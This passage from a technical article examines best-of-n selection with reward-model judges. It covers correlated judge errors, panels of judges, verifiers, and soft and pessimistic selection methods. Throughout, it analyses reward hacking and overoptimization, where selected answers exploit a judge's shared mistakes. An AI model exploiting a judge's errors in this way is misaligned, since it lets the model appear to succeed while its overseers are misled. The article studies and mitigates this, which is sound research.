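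Larger pools can favour the unrelated judge much more. The table uses the earlier model, in which half of the generator's answers are right and right answers score 1 point higher on average. The related judge adds 2 points to the 10% of wrong answers that contain a shared mistake. The unrelated judge doesn't add these points, but its scores are twice as noisy.

| Judge | Right–wrong pairs in the right order | Accuracy, 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
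|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related, shares a mistake | 71% | 68% | 55% | 36% |
| Unrelated, noisier | 64% | 68% | 78% | 84% |

A developer who compared these judges on pairs of answers would choose the related one, which is the wrong choice for a pool of 100.

A judge's general accuracy is still a good guide to how well it selects from small pools. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark with answers from many sources, then had each model choose among 16 answers from a single generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Benchmark score and average best-of-16 performance had a correlation of 0.87, so benchmark scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation in performance between judges. This limits how much family resemblance could matter at n = 16. The experiment did not include larger pools, where a shared mistake would have more effect.

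Lineage mattered more when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. The generator's average score over nine tests was 54.1 before this training. Reasonably accurate reward models built on the same starting model as the generator raised it to about 60. Those built on a different starting model often brought no improvement, even if their benchmark scores were high.

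This result favours a related judge, but it doesn't compare judges from different developers. Every reward model used the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) as the generator, and the example of a mismatched judge was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which comes from the same base model as Tulu. Reinforcement learning can also move a generator towards answers it almost never gave before, where a poorly matched judge may be unreliable, whereas best-of-16 cannot make any answer more than 16 times as likely. The finding is therefore weak evidence against using an outside judge for best-of-n, and the measured gains from outside judges in the previous section support using one.

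### Common and individual errors

Averaging several judges reduces only the errors on which they differ. Write judge j's error on an answer as

X_j = C + I_j,

where C is the common part, which every judge makes, and I_j is that judge's individual part. Suppose all the parts are independent of one another and every judge's error has variance σ². Let ρ now stand for the correlation between two judges' errors. The common part has variance ρσ² and each individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J judges divides the individual variance by J and leaves the common variance unchanged, so the average error has variance

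ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

Fully independent judges would need only

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

members to achieve the same variance. This is the effective number of judges. As J grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 4 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | none |
| 0.21 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
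| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the errors are normal, independent of quality and as variable as the true values, selecting the best of 100 draws with one judge raises expected quality by 1.77 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 raises it by 2.08, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it by only 2.13. Nine judges with independent errors would raise it by 2.38.

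A shared error that depends on quality is more dangerous, because averaging can strengthen its effect. In the model above, suppose a developer averages a huge number of judges that all share the mistake but have independent noise. The noise disappears, so every right answer scores 1, most wrong answers score 0, and wrong answers with the shared mistake score 2. Accuracy peaks at 77% with four draws, which is higher than with one related judge. But by 100 draws it is below 1%, compared with 55% for the single judge, because there is no noise left to let a right answer sometimes win by luck.

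The outcome can change if only some of the judges share the mistake. When a fraction s of them add the 2-point bonus, the average bonus is 2s. If fewer than half share the mistake, this is less than the 1-point advantage of right answers, so accuracy rises towards 100% as the panel grows. If more than half share it, the mistake remains however many judges there are.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

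Suppose three judges all treat minutes as hours in the earlier word problem. They agree perfectly, scoring answers A, B, C and D at 8, 6, 9 and 5. They would give the same scores if C really were worth 9, D were worth 5 and nobody had made a mistake.

Afrin and Shihab prove the general version. For any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero, adding h to each answer's true value and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Therefore, no calculation that uses only the scores can identify the judges' common error without further assumptions.

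Disagreement can even point in the wrong direction. If the judges have the same average error on a prompt, the expected variance of their scores around the panel's average is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

For four judges with σ = 1, the expected variance of their errors around the panel's average is 0.75 when the errors are independent and 0.075 when their correlation is 0.9. The variance of the average error itself rises from 0.25 to 0.925, so the panel whose judges agree more is much less reliable.

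Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found correlated errors in a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. On the main test, the average correlation between errors was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

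These figures don't apply directly to best-of-n. Kohli measured correlation across different items, but best-of-n depends on correlation across answers to the same prompt. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

### What panels gain in practice

Afrin and Shihab also bound the cost of errors in best-of-n. If the panel's average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, then

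expected value of the best candidate − expected value of the winner ≤ 2√(2v · log n).

The bound holds even if errors depend on quality. For normal errors, v is σ²/J_eff, so squaring the number of draws doesn't raise the bound if the effective number of judges, J_eff, doubles. The bound is the same for 16 draws with one judge as for about 420 draws with a panel equivalent to 2.18 judges.

However, the bound is very loose. In 120 simulated settings with normal errors, the actual loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. The bound can also be too weak to guarantee any improvement. If v equals the variance of the true values, the bound at 100 draws is 6.1 standard deviations, but the best candidate is expected to be only 2.5 standard deviations above the generator's average.

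In a test with real reward models, a panel of four from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 judges. At 32 draws, the panel overrated the winner by 33% less than a single judge did with one generator and 46% less with another. The gap in quality between the winner and the best candidate shrank by only 10% and 16%, respectively. A panel can therefore make the winner's score less inflated without choosing a much better answer.

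The figure of 1.5 may exaggerate the common error, because the researchers used another reward model's scores as the truth. Any mistake in that reference looks like a mistake that all four judges share. If the reference had independent errors as large as the judges' own, four judges with independent errors would appear to be worth only 1.6 independent judges. If the reference instead made the same mistakes as the judges, the comparison would miss those mistakes and understate the common error.

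Two references with independent errors would solve the first problem, because only the judges' own errors would appear in both comparisons. But the two references Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of −0.21 with each other on open-ended prompts, so at least one measured quality poorly on those prompts.

They avoided the issue in another experiment by checking final answers to school word problems. The generator, a 360-million-parameter model, solved about 3% of problems in one attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, selecting by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although the attempts included a correct answer on about 37%. The panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). More complicated ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest, did not clearly improve on the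 plain average.

Taking the lowest score looked more promising in earlier work. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Selecting by the lowest score or the penalized average led to no overoptimization with up to 12,500 draws. Selecting by the simple average did lead to overoptimization when the researchers deliberately reversed 25% of the training labels.

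The difference makes sense when a single judge makes a large error. If one of five judges overrates an answer by 10 points, the average rises by 2, but the lowest score doesn't change. Both cautious rules need at least one judge that doesn't make the error, so neither can detect an error that all the judges share. Coste and colleagues also used a larger reward model as the truth, so their results miss the same kind of error as the gold scores described earlier.

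Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in the same year. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, panels whose members had different pretraining runs resisted overoptimization better than panels that differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more diverse panels failed on some answers because all their members shared a weakness.

### Tests and proof checkers

Running a program or verifying a proof supplies information that the judges' scores lack, and even an imperfect check can help. In the shared-mistake model, if a test rejects 90% of the wrong answers that contain the mistake and passes everything else, the related judge's accuracy at 1,000 draws rises from 36% to about 85%. Accuracy would still eventually decline with more draws, because some overrated answers get through.

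The check must not repeat the generator's mistake. If the generator writes the tests for its own travel-time program, those tests may also treat minutes as hours. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement it receives, but that statement may not match the original question. A check also can't find a right answer that isn't in the pool. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator passed none of the test suites in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so every judge did equally badly.

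Known answers to a sample of prompts can also show how large a judge's errors are, though proving that they are small takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, the same researchers typically estimated an error variance of 0.017, but their method had to add about 0.61 to allow for sampling error, which made the resulting guarantee useless. They calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

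### Limiting n and softening the choice

The simplest cautious rule is to stop at the turnover point. Khalaf and colleagues estimate it from a sample of answers that have both judge scores and true scores. In the earlier notation, where Q(p) is the average true value of answers at rank p, their method looks for the n at which

∫ Q(p) · (1 + n log p) · pⁿ⁻¹ dp = 0.

The left side is the rate at which the winner's expected true value changes with n. This limit prevents later losses, but it can't recover value that the judge never finds. In the word problem with four equally common answers, the winner is worth only 5.5 even at the best n, while the best answer is worth 8. If increasing n lowers the winner's expected true value from the start, the best choice is a single draw.

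Soft best-of-n keeps a large pool but chooses from it at random, favouring higher scores. The probability of choosing answer i is proportional to e^(λU_i). With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues made the judge perfect except on the top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower true value. The best λ gave about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onward.

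Softening mainly reduces the effect of rare, extreme errors. Aminian and colleagues measure the judge's error by

(1/λ) · log E[e^(λX²)].

For λ close to 0 this is the average squared error. As λ increases, it approaches the square of the largest error the judge makes on any answer. In their analysis and experiments, softening helps most when the judge is poor.

Soft selection helps less when overrated answers are common. In the word problem, with a large pool, no λ raises the expected value above 5.33. The best λ also depends on the type of error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with 75 candidates per choice. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error. The paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

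### Pessimistic selection and "caution"

Huang and colleagues limit how much more likely selection can make any answer, however large the pool. Their method gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (U − c)/β).

The cutoff c makes the weights average 1 over the generator's answers, and β sets how cautious the selection is. The algorithm draws n answers to estimate c. It then goes through them in turn, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

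If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the method can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as it is under the generator. An overrated answer that the generator produces 0.1% of the time is then selected at most 1.1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000 if the judge always ranks it first. The method gives little protection against an overrated answer that makes up 5% of the output, because the limit is then 55%.

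In tests with the generator Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 draws, the method removed the harm from OASST, the weakest judge. Accuracy on school word problems ended 0.9% above that of a single draw, instead of 5.6% below. That gain was within the margin of error, so the test didn't show that using this judge helped. With the two best judges, the method did about as well as ordinary best-of-n. The researchers picked the best β for each combination, which gave their method some advantage.

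Yu and colleagues instead penalise individual answers that look unusual. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the generator's typical answers. The network reproduces these features less accurately on unfamiliar text, so its squared prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method, called "caution", subtracts a multiple of this error from the judge's score and returns the answer with the highest result. The table shows accuracy at 512 draws.

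| Test | Judge's score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the researchers trained the network only on GSM8K problems. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the judge's score worked best on the two harder tests. Some of the improvement probably comes from formatting, because the generator's typical GSM8K answers follow the required format. The badly formatted wrong answer that the judge had ranked first out of 1,000 fell to 996th, and the correct, properly formatted one rose from 976th to first.

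### When the overrated answers are familiar

The argument for cautious selection assumes, as Yu and colleagues state explicitly, that the judge is accurate on typical answers. A judge that shares its generator's usual mistakes violates this assumption.

For example, suppose 30% of the generator's answers are right and the judge scores them 0.9. It scores most wrong answers 0, but it scores one kind of wrong answer 1. The table shows how often each method returns a right answer. The soft and pessimistic rules use a very large pool and the best possible setting, and the last two rows use 1,000 draws.

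| Method | Overrated answers are 0.1% of output | Overrated answers are 40% of output |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 30% | 30% |
| Best-of-n with the best n | 98% | 30% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 37% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-n | 99% | 36% |
| Pessimistic selection | 99.6% | 40% |
| Strong penalty for rare answers | 100% | 0% |
| Average with a second judge that scores the overrated answers 0 | 100% | 100% |

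When the overrated answers are rare, every cautious method works well. When they are common, the soft and pessimistic rules still help a little because they discard the answers that the judge correctly scores 0. The remaining answers are either right or overrated, and the overrated ones are more common. Because these rules favour higher scores, they can't return a right answer more than 30/70 of the time, or 43%. The penalty for rare answers doesn't help, because the overrated answer is the most common one in the pool. The second judge solves the problem in both cases because it doesn't make the same mistake.

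Huang and colleagues prove that frequent errors limit any method that relies on one judge's scores and the generator's probabilities. Suppose an ideal method would always give an excellent answer that the generator produces one time in 16. If the judge's average squared error is ε², every such method has some case in which it falls short of the ideal by at least ε. Overrating 0.1% of the generator's answers by a full point makes ε about 0.03, but overrating 40% of them by the same amount makes it about 0.63.
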